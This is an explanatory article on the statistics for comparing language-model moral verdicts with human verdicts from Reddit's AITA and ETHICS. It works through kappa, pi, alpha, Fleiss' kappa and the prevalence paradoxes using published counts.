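# Measuring agreement between model and human moral verdicts when one verdict dominates: kappa, alpha and their alternatives

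## Moral verdicts, agreement tables and agreement by chance

Researchers who study the moral judgment of language models mostly give a model cases that people have already judged and count how often the two verdicts match. The resulting percentage is easy to misread because one verdict dominates many collections of moral cases. If people answered "not wrong" to nine cases in ten, a model that answers "not wrong" to every case will match them nine times in ten. Statisticians have devised corrections for this, of which Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are the best known, but the corrections can also behave oddly. The raw percentage and the corrections are all calculated from the same small table of counts.

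A *verdict* is the moral judgment that a person or a model gives about one case. The *reference verdict* is the human verdict that researchers compare the model's verdict to.

### Where the verdicts come from

Much of the data comes from r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit community where people describe a conflict they were involved in and ask who was in the wrong. Commenters reply with one of five labels: YTA (the narrator is at fault), NTA (the other party is), ESH (everyone is), NAH (no one is) or INFO (the story leaves out too much to tell). Readers vote comments up or down, and the label in the highest-scoring comment becomes the community's official verdict.

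Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 of these posts to seven models and made each model choose one of the five labels. In one post, the narrator's socially anxious sister had asked her to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception, and the narrator had told her to do it herself. The top comment's verdict was YTA. Two of the seven models agreed, two answered NTA, two NAH and one ESH. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose this post partly because the models' answers varied, so it is not typical. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses 2,939 posts from early 2025 from the same community, with the same five labels.

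The top comment is only one possible source for a thread's reference verdict. *Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) gathered 32,766 AITA stories with 626,714 individual judgments and gave each story the label that most of its commenters chose. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) dropped INFO and merged the other four labels into narrator at fault (YTA and ESH) and narrator not at fault (NTA and NAH).

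ETHICS is a benchmark that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Its commonsense morality section has about 21,000 first-person scenarios. The model must label each one "wrong" if the narrator clearly should not have acted that way, and "not wrong" otherwise. Paid online workers wrote the short scenarios, which are one or two sentences long. The long ones are Reddit posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement among the voters. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to avoid dilemmas, so breaking into a building counts as wrong, even though a firefighter might have good reason to do it. They had other workers relabel the scenarios, threw out those with low agreement, and kept about a thousand contested Reddit stories in a separate set.

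Psychologists more often ask *how* wrong an act is, on a short ordered scale called a Likert scale. A common source of acts to rate is the Moral Foundations Vignettes, single sentences in which "you see" somebody misbehave, such as a boy who skips a queue because his friend works there, or a morgue employee who eats pizza off a corpse. In the psychological study *Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women*, participants rated such scenes from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (extremely wrong). *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reuses the vignettes along with average human ratings on a five-point scale. For example, a professor who gives a student a bad grade out of dislike is rated 3.7, and an ambassador who jokes abroad about how stupid his countrymen are is rated 2.8.

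Ratings can show differences that a yes-or-no label would hide. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people and a GPT-4 model rated the morality of a person who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. The human average was 2.56 and the model's was 3.70. When the ending was changed to "before buying food for their children", the human average fell to −0.32 and the model's rose slightly, to 3.81. To turn such ratings into verdicts, a researcher has to choose a cut point, the rating at which "not wrong" becomes "wrong".

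### The agreement table

Suppose a model and a human reference each give one of two verdicts to the same 100 scenarios. Each scenario then falls into one of four cells. The counts below are invented.

| | Human: wrong | Human: not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: wrong** | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| **Model: not wrong** | 10 | 72 | 82 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The two verdicts match in the top left and bottom right cells, so the *observed agreement* is (10 + 72)/100, or 82%. Many papers call this figure accuracy, and statisticians write it as Po.

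The totals at the edges of the table describe the human and model verdicts separately. *Prevalence* is the share of cases that have a given verdict in the human reference, here 20% for "wrong" and 80% for "not wrong". A *verdict rate* is the share of cases to which one rater, human or model, gives a certain verdict. The model's verdict rate for "wrong" is 18%, close to the human 20%, but two raters with similar rates can still disagree about which cases are wrong. Of the 20 scenarios that people called wrong, the model called only 10 wrong. That share, 50%, is the model's *recall* for "wrong". Its recall for "not wrong" is 72 out of 80, or 90%.

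So a model with 82% agreement misses half of the wrongdoing in the set. A useful first comparison is with the *constant verdict*, an imaginary rater that gives every case the most common verdict. On these 100 scenarios, it always answers "not wrong", matches the human reference 80 times, and has a recall of zero for "wrong". The model's observed agreement is two percentage points higher.

### Why one verdict usually dominates

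The constant verdict does well when one verdict dominates, as on AITA. In the posts that Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected, 76.4% of the top comments gave the verdict NTA. Part of the reason must be that readers see only the account of the person being judged. Another reason may be that people who know they behaved badly have less cause to ask, but the counts cannot confirm this.

Reducing a whole thread to one label makes the skew worse. If 60% of the commenters under every post answered NTA, NTA would be the majority verdict on every post. The size of this effect can be estimated from the Scruples data. Lourie and colleagues tested a baseline that ignores the story and uses only how common each label is, so its best guess is always that the other party is wrong. They scored it by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five labels. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of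 a rater's uses of a label that the reference confirms. The baseline scored 0.164 on their development set. A constant verdict scores zero on the four labels it never uses, so its F1 on the remaining one must be five times 0.164, or 0.82. With a recall of 1, that requires a precision of about 0.69 (calculated here from the published score). The other party is therefore in the wrong in roughly 69% of the stories, although only 54.4% of the individual judgments in the same set go that way. Part of the gap may instead arise because a story with thousands of comments counts far more in the tally of judgments than a story with eight.

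The skew in verdicts on vignettes comes from how the vignettes are written. A writer who wants clear answers will avoid borderline cases, and if the study is about moral violations, the clear cases will all be wrong acts. Every item in the Moral Foundations Vignettes shows somebody doing something objectionable. Model ratings can also cluster at one end of a scale. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026), two models rated ten kinds of act from 0 to 100, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gave killing an average of 99.5 with almost no variation. A cut point anywhere near the middle of that scale would classify every one of those ratings as "wrong".

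Clear answers do not always produce skew, however. For the short scenarios in ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers to write one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. For the long scenarios, they discarded posts at random until the labels balanced, so random guessing scores 50%. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose mostly divisive posts for their set of 135 from AITA. In 105 of these, the less popular verdict had at least 30% of the votes.

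Whoever builds the dataset therefore partly decides how common each verdict is. An accuracy of 80% is less impressive on unfiltered AITA posts than on balanced ETHICS items, because a model may be able to score about that well on the AITA posts by always giving the most common verdict.

### Agreement between raters who ignore the cases

Two raters can agree on many scenarios without looking at them, and the constant verdict is an extreme case of this. Suppose each rater answers "not wrong" at random 70% of the time, independently of the other. Both will answer "not wrong" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and "wrong" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they will agree on 58%.

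| Each rater answers "not wrong" | Both "not wrong" | Both "wrong" | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% of the time | 49% | 9% | 58% |
| 90% of the time | 81% | 1% | 82% |

In the last row, two people who have not read the cases agree on 82% of them, the same figure as the model in the invented table. They agree only by chance, and nearly always on the common verdict. They agree that something is wrong in just one case out of a hundred.

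When the two raters have different verdict rates, the same multiplication uses each rater's own rate. In the invented table, the human reference has "not wrong" in 80% of cases and the model in 82%, so random answers at those rates would match in 0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 69% of cases. The model's actual agreement of 82% is 13 points above that baseline, but only 2 points above the constant verdict.

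The two baselines differ because a random rater scatters its 18 answers of "wrong" over the whole set, and most of them fall on scenarios that people thought were fine. A rater who never answers "wrong" avoids those misses. In general, if the common verdict has prevalence p, a rater who always gives it matches the reference in a proportion p of the cases. A random rater who uses the verdicts at the same rates as the reference matches in p² + (1 − p)² on average. The difference is (1 − p)(2p − 1), which cannot be negative when p is at least one half. Among raters who don't read the cases, one who always gives the common verdict has the highest expected raw accuracy.

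But the constant verdict does no better than chance when its own verdict rates are included in the multiplication. It answers "not wrong" 100% of the time, so its agreement by chance with the reference is 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 80%, the same as its actual agreement. Kappa and related coefficients use this idea to count only agreement beyond what the verdict rates alone would produce. The word "chance" is slightly misleading, since no one assumes that a language model answers at random. The coefficients differ in whose verdict rates they use and how they use them.

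### Interchangeable raters or a trusted standard

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) notes that agreement between a rater and a gold standard is often called *validity*, and agreement between two raters without a gold standard is often called *reliability*. For example, a radiologist's readings of scans can be tested for validity against biopsies that later establish what was there. If there are no biopsies and two radiologists read the same scans, their agreement shows only whether one could stand in for the other.

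Observed agreement stays the same when the two raters swap places, but recall can change because it takes one rater as the standard. In the invented table, the model matched 10 of the 20 "wrong" verdicts that people gave, a recall of 50%. With the model as the standard, people matched 10 of its 18 "wrong" verdicts, a recall of 56%. There is no reason to prefer either number when measuring reliability.

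Moral verdicts fall between the two. Chen and colleagues point out that everyday moral disagreements do not generally have the independently checkable answers that many factual questions have, and that a count of other people's judgments does not establish which verdict is correct. This is a reason not to treat agreement as a measure of validity. Yet the human reference is seldom just one more rater. When 95% of a hundred or more voters condemn what a narrator did, their verdict is strong evidence of what that community thinks, and a model that answers otherwise has mispredicted the community, whether or not its answer is morally correct. Lourie and colleagues define the task as predicting whom a given community would consider in the wrong. For that task, agreement does measure validity, with the community's opinion as the standard.

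A verdict that differs from a human label may not be a moral mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues had English-speaking workers in India relabel the short commonsense scenarios in ETHICS, ten workers to a scenario, and the majority verdicts matched the original labels 93.9% of the time. They suspect that unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings explain many of the mismatches, with some real cultural difference as well. They do not conclude that the workers made moral mistakes in the other 6.1% of cases, which would follow if the original labels were a gold standard. A model's mismatches deserve the same caution. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared models with the majority verdict of three annotators on 500 items drawn from ETHICS, and the best model matched on 88.9%. They treat the majority as a practical point of comparison, not as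 moral truth, which leaves open whether the other 11% are errors or dissent.

Researchers' choice of statistic reflects the same uncertainty. Hendrycks and colleagues report plain accuracy for commonsense morality, as one would with a trusted answer key. Sachdeva and van Nuenen compute Krippendorff's alpha between each model and the Redditors, which treats the community as one more annotator. Machidon and colleagues report both percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa.

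## Calculating kappa, alpha and related coefficients from one table

The four counts in an agreement table are enough to calculate kappa, alpha and related coefficients. *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2025) gives those counts for a comparison of five language models with Reddit. The paper doesn't report kappa or alpha, so the coefficients below are calculated from its counts.

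### The study and its counts

Li and colleagues collected 847 top-rated AITA posts from 2018 to 2025, along with the official verdict on each. They counted "Asshole" as YTA, merged "Not the A-hole" and "No A-holes here" into NTA, and removed ambiguous or contested cases. The final set has 454 YTA and 393 NTA posts. This split is close to even, whereas about three quarters of the top comments in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's sample were NTA.

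The models were OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.0 Sonnet and two Chinese models, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1. The prompt told each model to act as an impartial evaluator, decide whether the person had "acted like an asshole", and answer Y or N with a short explanation. Li and colleagues took the majority vote of the five. The vote was tied on 34 posts, so at least one model must have given no usable verdict on each of them. Excluding the ties leaves 813 posts.

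| | Reddit: YTA | Reddit: NTA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models: YTA** | 276 | 38 | 314 |
| **Models: NTA** | 155 | 344 | 499 |
| **Total** | 431 | 382 | 813 |

The models were more lenient than Reddit. They cleared 36.0% of the narrators Reddit condemned and condemned 9.9% of those it cleared. If neither were more lenient, the 193 disagreements would split roughly in half, but the models were more lenient in 155 and Reddit in 38. Li and colleagues checked this with McNemar's test, which divides the squared difference between the two counts by their sum, giving 117²/193 = 70.9. A value that large would arise by chance in far fewer than one in a thousand studies.

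The size of the bias varied considerably between models. OpenAI o4-mini matched Reddit on 50.9% of the YTA posts and 89.3% of the NTA posts, whereas Gemini matched it on 73.8% and 74.8%. When Li and colleagues had the posts translated into Chinese, DeepSeek and Qwen condemned far fewer of the narrators in the YTA posts, while Claude's verdicts stayed stable. DeepSeek did the translating, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the language from the effect of the translation. All the results come from a single prompt.

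The study's agreement figures depend on how ties count. Li and colleagues give the majority vote's agreement on YTA posts as 60.8% in one place, which is 276 of all 454 posts and counts a tie as a miss. The table above leaves ties out, which gives 276 of 431, or 64.0%.

### Cohen's kappa

Observed agreement comes first. The two verdicts match on 276 + 344 = 620 posts, so Po = 620/813 = 0.763.

Jacob Cohen, who published kappa in 1960, calculated the agreement expected by chance from each rater's own verdict rates. Reddit's rate for YTA is 431/813 = 0.530 and the models' is 314/813 = 0.386. At these rates, two raters who ignored the posts would both say YTA on 0.530 × 0.386 of them and both say NTA on 0.470 × 0.614. The sum is the expected chance agreement, Pe = 0.493.

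Kappa is then

κ = (Po − Pe)/(1 − Pe) = (0.763 − 0.493)/(1 − 0.493) = 0.53.

The fraction is easier to understand as counts of posts. At these rates, chance would produce about 401 matches, which leaves 412 posts on which the two sides could do better than chance. They matched on 620, which is 219 more than chance would produce, and 219/412 is about 0.53. So a kappa of 0.53 means that the models achieved 53% of the agreement available beyond chance, not that they were right about 53% of the posts.

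Kappa is 1 when the raters match on every case, 0 when they match exactly as often as expected from their verdict rates, and negative when they match less often than that. With more than two verdicts, the expected agreement is still the sum of the products of the two raters' rates for each verdict.

### Scott's pi

William Scott had proposed a similar coefficient, pi, in 1955. It has the same form as kappa, but Scott averaged the two raters' rates before multiplying. The average rate for YTA is (0.530 + 0.386)/2 = 0.458, so

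Pe = 0.458² + 0.542² = 0.503, and π = (0.763 − 0.503)/(1 − 0.503) = 0.52.

Scott's expected agreement exceeds Cohen's by half the square of the gap between the raters' rates. Here the gap is 0.144, so the difference is about 0.01. Because a square cannot be negative, pi is never higher than kappa. They are equal when the two raters' rates are the same.

Either pi or kappa can be used when the two raters give verdicts at different rates, as the models and Reddit do in the table above. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), say that pi, which averages those rates, is about the chance agreement of two arbitrary raters from the pool, while kappa is about the chance agreement of the two particular raters who produced the data. A researcher should choose between them based on the research question. Honda and Ohyama (2020), in *Homogeneity score test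 of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, describe pi as assuming that the two raters have the same probability of giving each verdict, which would rule it out for this table, but Artstein and Poesio had already called this view a misconception.

### Krippendorff's alpha

For two raters and unordered verdicts, Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same number as pi, but it is calculated differently. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) starts from a *coincidence matrix*, which counts pairs of verdicts instead of cases. Each post's pair of verdicts is counted twice, once in each order. A post that both raters called YTA therefore adds two YTA–YTA pairs, while a post on which they differed adds one YTA–NTA pair and one NTA–YTA pair.

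| | YTA | NTA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **YTA** | 552 | 193 | 745 |
| **NTA** | 193 | 688 | 881 |
| **Total** | 745 | 881 | 1,626 |

The total is now 1,626 verdicts, two for each of the 813 posts. The matrix is symmetrical and no longer separates the models' verdicts from Reddit's. It combines the 155 lenient mismatches and the 38 harsh ones into a single figure of 193, so it can't show that the models were more lenient.

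Krippendorff then compares disagreements:

α = 1 − Do/De.

The observed disagreement, Do, is the share of pairs that do not match, which is 386/1,626 = 0.237. The expected disagreement, De, is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random without replacement from all 1,626 differ, which is 2 × 745 × 881/(1,626 × 1,625) = 0.497. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.237/0.497 = 0.52.

With only two possible verdicts, the formula for alpha simplifies to 1 − (n − 1) × m/(a × b), where n is the total number of verdicts, m is the number of mismatched cases, and a and b are the totals for each verdict. Here alpha is 1 − 1,625 × 193/(745 × 881) = 0.522.

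Alpha differs from Scott's pi only in that the first verdict is not put back before the second is drawn. Pi's squared proportions in effect put it back, which lets a verdict pair with itself and makes chance agreement look slightly too high. Alpha corrects for this and equals π + (1 − π)/n, where n is the total number of verdicts. With 1,626 verdicts, the correction adds only 0.0003, but it can matter in a small pilot study. In an example of Krippendorff's, two observers judge ten items and match on six. Alpha is 0.095 and pi is 0.048 (calculated here), so the correction doubles the value, though both are close to zero.

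For yes-or-no verdicts, counting disagreements instead of agreements gives the same coefficient. Counting disagreements helps when some mismatches are worse than others, as with ratings on an ordered scale, because each kind of mismatch can have its own weight.

| Coefficient | Agreement by chance | Pe on this table | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Multiply the two raters' own rates | 0.493 | 0.532 |
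| Scott's pi | Average the rates, then square | 0.503 | 0.522 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Draw two verdicts from the pool without replacement | 0.503 | 0.522 |

### Where kappa and alpha part ways

On this table the choice changes the result by only 0.01, but it matters more when a rater's verdict rates are far from the reference rates. For example, suppose Reddit judged 180 of 1,000 AITA posts YTA and a rater answers NTA every time. Observed agreement is 82%. Cohen's expected agreement is also 82%, so kappa is exactly 0.

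For alpha, the pool holds 180 YTA verdicts, all from Reddit, and 1,820 NTA verdicts. There are 180 mismatches, so

α = 1 − 1,999 × 180/(180 × 1,820) = −0.10.

Alpha is negative here because the constant verdict is never YTA, while Reddit's verdict is YTA on 18% of posts, and that mismatch in rates counts as disagreement. The negative value does not mean that the constant verdict reverses the moral distinction, since it is the same for every post. A rater who said YTA at random on 18% of posts would avoid this penalty.

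| Rater (invented) | Observed agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always NTA | 82% | 0 | −0.10 |
| YTA at random, 18% of the time (on average) | 70% | 0 | 0 |

The constant verdict scores higher on raw accuracy, the random rater scores higher on alpha, and the two tie on kappa, although neither rater has read the posts. Kappa is therefore more convenient than alpha for someone who wants zero to mean "this model cannot tell the cases apart".

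Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this feature of kappa a defect. They want a coefficient that doesn't depend on which observers did the coding, and they object that Cohen's formula calculates chance agreement from each rater's own verdict rates. For a fixed number of matches, two raters then get a higher kappa if their verdict rates differ than if they are the same. Hayes and Krippendorff regard a systematic difference between raters as evidence of unreliable data, so they think it should never raise the score.

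Artstein and Poesio find this less paradoxical than it sounds. They imagine an investor with two analysts, an optimist who tends to say "buy" and a pessimist who tends to say "sell". The two will agree less often than a pair of like-minded analysts, so their advice is less reproducible, and pi is the right measure of that. But when they do agree on a stock, their advice deserves more trust, and kappa captures some of this. Li and colleagues' table shows a similar pattern. Reddit had also condemned the narrator in 276 of the 314 cases (88%) where the lenient models did, but it had cleared only 69% of the narrators the models cleared.

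Which view fits a study of moral judgment depends on what the model is for. If its verdicts are to replace the community's, excessive leniency counts as a fault, and pi or alpha is the better choice. If the question is whether the model distinguishes blameworthy from blameless conduct, wherever it draws the line, kappa has the stronger case. In practice, researchers often follow the custom of their field instead. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) notes that alpha dominates in communication research and kappa in other fields.

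Rebuilding each model's table from its published percentages, and treating every miss as the opposite verdict, gives Gemini a kappa and an alpha of 0.48. For o4-mini, the most lenient of the five models, kappa is 0.39 and alpha is 0.36 (calculated here). That difference of 0.03 is unlikely to change anyone's conclusion. Neither coefficient shows that o4-mini is lenient, so readers need the two mismatch counts to see it.

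### Several raters and missing verdicts

Kappa and pi, as calculated so far, compare two raters. Joseph Fleiss extended the method to any number of raters in 1971. For each case, he calculated the share of rater pairs that agree. If five models split 4–1 on a post, 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so agreement on that post is 0.6. A 3–2 split gives 0.4. If c raters judge a case and n of them give a particular verdict, agreement on that case is the sum of n(n − 1) over all verdicts, divided by c(c − 1). Po is the average agreement over all cases. Pe is the sum of the squared verdict rates among all raters' verdicts combined, as in Scott's pi.

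Here is an invented set of ten posts judged by five models.

| Split (YTA–NTA) | Number of posts | Agreement on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6 | 1.0 |
| 5–0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1–4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 3–2 | 1 | 0.4 |

Po is (7 × 1 + 2 × 0.6 + 0.4)/10 = 0.86. Ten of the models' 50 verdicts were YTA, so Pe = 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. The coefficient is (0.86 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.56, and alpha, which adds a small correction, is 0.57.

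Fleiss called his coefficient kappa, which has caused confusion because it pools the raters' verdict rates and so, with two raters, equals Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa. Artstein and Poesio report that in computational linguistics "kappa" has usually meant Fleiss' version since the mid-1990s. Cohen's kappa also has a true extension to many raters, and Gwet, in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), describes another that averages kappa over all pairs of raters. The choice between pooled and individual rates matters less as raters are added. In an annotation study with 18 people, Artstein and Poesio found that it never made a difference beyond the third decimal place.

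The 0.56 above measures how well five models agree with one another, and they could agree perfectly while all differing from Reddit's verdicts. Adding Reddit as a sixth rater does not solve this, because 10 of the 15 pairs of raters would still consist of two models. To measure how well models match people, a researcher should calculate a separate coefficient for each model against the human reference, as Sachdeva and van Nuenen did with alpha.

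Fleiss' formula also needs the same number of verdicts on every case. Moral judgment data often don't meet this requirement, because models refuse or give unusable answers and Reddit threads get anywhere from a handful of comments to thousands. Alpha is the practical choice for such data because Krippendorff builds the coincidence matrix from whatever verdicts exist. A case with m verdicts adds all its ordered pairs, each weighted by 1/(m − 1) so that every verdict counts once. A case with a single verdict has no pairs and drops out. Krippendorff's own example has four observers and twelve items, with 7 of the 48 values missing, and gives an alpha of 0.743.

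If two models return YTA, two return NTA and the fifth gives no answer, the majority vote is tied. Li and colleagues excluded such posts from their table. Calculating alpha among the models would keep the post, adding four verdicts and considerable disagreement. Alpha also suits threads whose commenters differ from post to post, because Cohen's kappa needs each rater's own verdict rates, which mean little for someone who commented once. However, alpha gives long threads more weight because it counts every verdict equally.

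### Labels for the result

Papers often describe a coefficient with a word. The usual source is *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which proposed these labels for kappa.

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

By this scale, the 0.53 between the models and Reddit is "moderate". Landis and Koch introduced the scale to keep their wording consistent in one worked example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four grades of certainty about multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" but useful as benchmarks for discussing that example. The neurologists chose the same grade for 43% of the 149 patients from Winnipeg. Kappa for these patients is 0.208 (calculated here), which falls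 between the top of "slight" (0.20) and the bottom of "fair" (0.21).

Krippendorff's standard is much stricter. According to Artstein and Poesio, researchers took a rule from his 1980 textbook that a value above 0.8 is good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 allows tentative conclusions. By that rule, the agreement of 0.52 or 0.53 between the models and Reddit is too low for even a tentative conclusion. Krippendorff had offered the lower limit very cautiously, and he later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard".

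Part of the conflict comes from a difference in purpose. Krippendorff was asking whether researchers can safely build an analysis on labels that a few trained people produced from written instructions. Comparing a model with a crowd of strangers has a different purpose, and the crowd itself might fail his test. Terms like "substantial" also don't account for how common each verdict is, although a model whose recall for YTA and for NTA stayed the same would get a lower kappa on a more lopsided set of posts. Artstein and Poesio, after reviewing a decade of experience in their field, describe deciding what level is adequate as "little more than a black art". A paper that calls its agreement "substantial" should therefore also report the coefficient and the four counts behind it.

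## How a dominant verdict changes kappa

"High agreement but low kappa", a 1990 paper on medical statistics by Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti, described two counterintuitive results that statisticians have argued about ever since. Both matter for moral judgment data, where two raters often favour the same verdict and sometimes favour it to different degrees.

### The two paradoxes

Hertzberg, Xu and Haber (2006) reprint Feinstein and Cicchetti's tables in *Restricted Quasi-Independent Model Resolves Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa*. In each table, two raters answer "yes" or "no" for each of 100 cases.

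| Table | Both "yes" | Only first rater "yes" | Only second rater "yes" | Both "no" | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |
| C | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 0.13 |
| D | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 0.26 |

Tables A and B show the better-known paradox. The raters agree on 85 cases in both, but kappa in B is less than half of kappa in A. The raters in A use the two answers about equally often, so chance would give them 50% agreement. In B, one rater answers "yes" to 90 cases and the other to 85, so chance would give them 78%. Their agreement could exceed chance by at most 22 percentage points, and it exceeded chance by 7.

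Tables C and D show the other paradox, which Hayes and Krippendorff consider a defect in kappa. The first rater answers "yes" 60 times in both tables. The second rater answers "yes" 70 times in C and only 30 times in D, so the raters in D disagree more about how common "yes" is. Yet kappa is twice as high in D as in C.

Neither result depends on the particular numbers chosen. Warrens, in *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010), proved that, for the same level of agreement, kappa is also higher for raters with differing verdict rates when there are more than two verdicts. A later paper, *On Marginal Dependencies of the 2 × 2 Kappa*, gives a rule for the two-verdict case: chance agreement is above one half if both raters favour the same verdict and below one half if they favour opposite verdicts. Warrens' examples all have 80% agreement, but kappa is 0.52 when both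 raters lean the same way, 0.60 when one of them splits evenly and 0.62 when they lean opposite ways.

Warrens thinks that raters seldom favor opposite categories in practice, because researchers use experts or train their novices. Li and colleagues' comparison of five models with Reddit is an exception. Nobody had trained the Redditors and the models to a common standard, and most of Reddit's verdicts were YTA while most of the models' were NTA.

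### The prevalence index and the bias index

Ted Byrt, Janet Bishop and John Carlin proposed in 1993 that researchers report two more numbers alongside kappa, so that readers can see these effects. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* gives the formulas, which in words are:

- prevalence index (PI) = (cases both call "yes" − cases both call "no") / all cases
- bias index (BI) = (cases only the first rater calls "yes" − cases only the second does) / all cases

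The prevalence index runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when the two answers are about equally common. It leaves out the cases on which the raters differ, so despite its name it is not the prevalence in the human reference. The bias index is the difference between the raters' "yes" rates.

Together the two indices determine Cohen's chance agreement. Writing each rater's verdict rate in terms of PI and BI and multiplying out gives

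Pe = ½(1 + PI² − BI²).

A lopsided set of verdicts raises chance agreement and a difference between the raters lowers it, which accounts for both paradoxes.

| Table | PI | BI | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.54 |
| D | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Tables C and D have the same values of PI and BI, but swapped and with different signs. The tables therefore differ both in how lopsided the verdicts are and in how far the raters' rates diverge. Scott's pi helps to separate the two effects because it averages the raters' rates, which removes BI from the formula for chance agreement and leaves ½(1 + PI²). Pi is 0.12 for table C and 0.19 for table D (calculated here), so a little over half of the rise in kappa from C to D comes from the more even verdicts rather than from the raters' diverging rates.

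Chance agreement depends on the squares of the two indices, so small values barely change it. A prevalence index of 0.3 adds 4.5 percentage points to chance agreement, and one of 0.8 adds 32. For the Reddit table, with the models as first rater and YTA as "yes", we calculated a prevalence index of −0.08 and a bias index of −0.14. Neither changes chance agreement by more than about one percentage point.

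### Deriving kappa from the recalls

The comparison between tables A and B is flawed because the raters are not equally good at telling the cases apart in the two tables, even though they agree equally often. With the first rater as the reference, the second rater in A matched 82% of the "yes" answers and 88% of the "no" answers. In B, the second rater matched 89% of the "yes" answers but only 5 of the 10 "no" answers.

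The same thing happens in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, which starts from real ratings of 60 eyes as "breeding yes" or "breeding no". The examiners agreed on 53 eyes, 52 of them "yes", and kappa was 0.18. Rearranging the matches by hand into 27 "yes" and 26 "no" kept agreement at 88% but raised kappa to 0.77. But in the real data the examiners agreed on one of the eight eyes that at least one of them had marked "no", compared with 26 of 33 in the rearranged data. Changing the mix of cases while holding raw agreement fixed therefore also changes how good the raters are.

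A fairer test holds the model's recall for each verdict fixed. Let p be the prevalence of YTA in the human reference and q the model's verdict rate for YTA. Let J be the model's recall for YTA plus its recall for NTA, minus 1, which medical statisticians call Youden's index. J is 1 for a model that matches every verdict and 0 for one that ignores the posts.

The formula for kappa then takes four steps.

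1. The model and the reference both say YTA on a share of posts equal to p times the recall for YTA. Chance would give p × q.
2. The model's rate q is made up of the YTA posts it catches and the NTA posts it wrongly condemns: q = p × (recall for YTA) + (1 − p) × (1 − recall for NTA). Subtracting this from the recall for YTA leaves (1 − p)J.
3. Matches on YTA therefore exceed chance by p(1 − p)J. The row and column totals are fixed, so matches on NTA exceed chance by the same amount, and Po − Pe = 2p(1 − p)J.
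4. The room for improvement, 1 − Pe, is the probability that two random answers at these rates differ. That is p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), or p + q − 2pq.

Dividing the third result by the fourth gives

κ = 2p(1 − p)J / (p + q − 2pq).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the reference is evenly split and 0.0475 when only 5% of the posts are YTA. The denominator also shrinks as YTA posts become rarer, but it approaches the share of NTA posts that the model labels YTA, not zero. So if the model labels some NTA posts YTA, kappa falls towards zero as the share of YTA posts does, however large J is.

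### The Reddit table with fewer condemned narrators

In Li and colleagues' data, the models' majority vote had a recall of 0.640 for YTA and 0.901 for NTA, so J is 0.541. The formula shows how kappa would change if the models kept these recalls on sets of posts with fewer condemned narrators (calculated here).

| Share of posts that are YTA | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
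| 53% (the actual data) | 0.763 | 0.493 | 0.53 |
| 35% | 0.809 | 0.563 | 0.56 |
| 18% | 0.854 | 0.694 | 0.52 |
| 10% | 0.875 | 0.777 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.898 | 0.887 | 0.09 |

Raw agreement rises with each row of the table, even though the models are no better at judging. They match human verdicts more often when humans clear the narrator than when humans condemn the narrator, and each row has more cleared narrators. Kappa barely changes as the share of condemned narrators falls from 53% to 18%, then drops steeply at lower shares. Unfiltered AITA posts are about as skewed as the 18% row or a little less so, so the usual warning about kappa and skewed data hardly applies to them.

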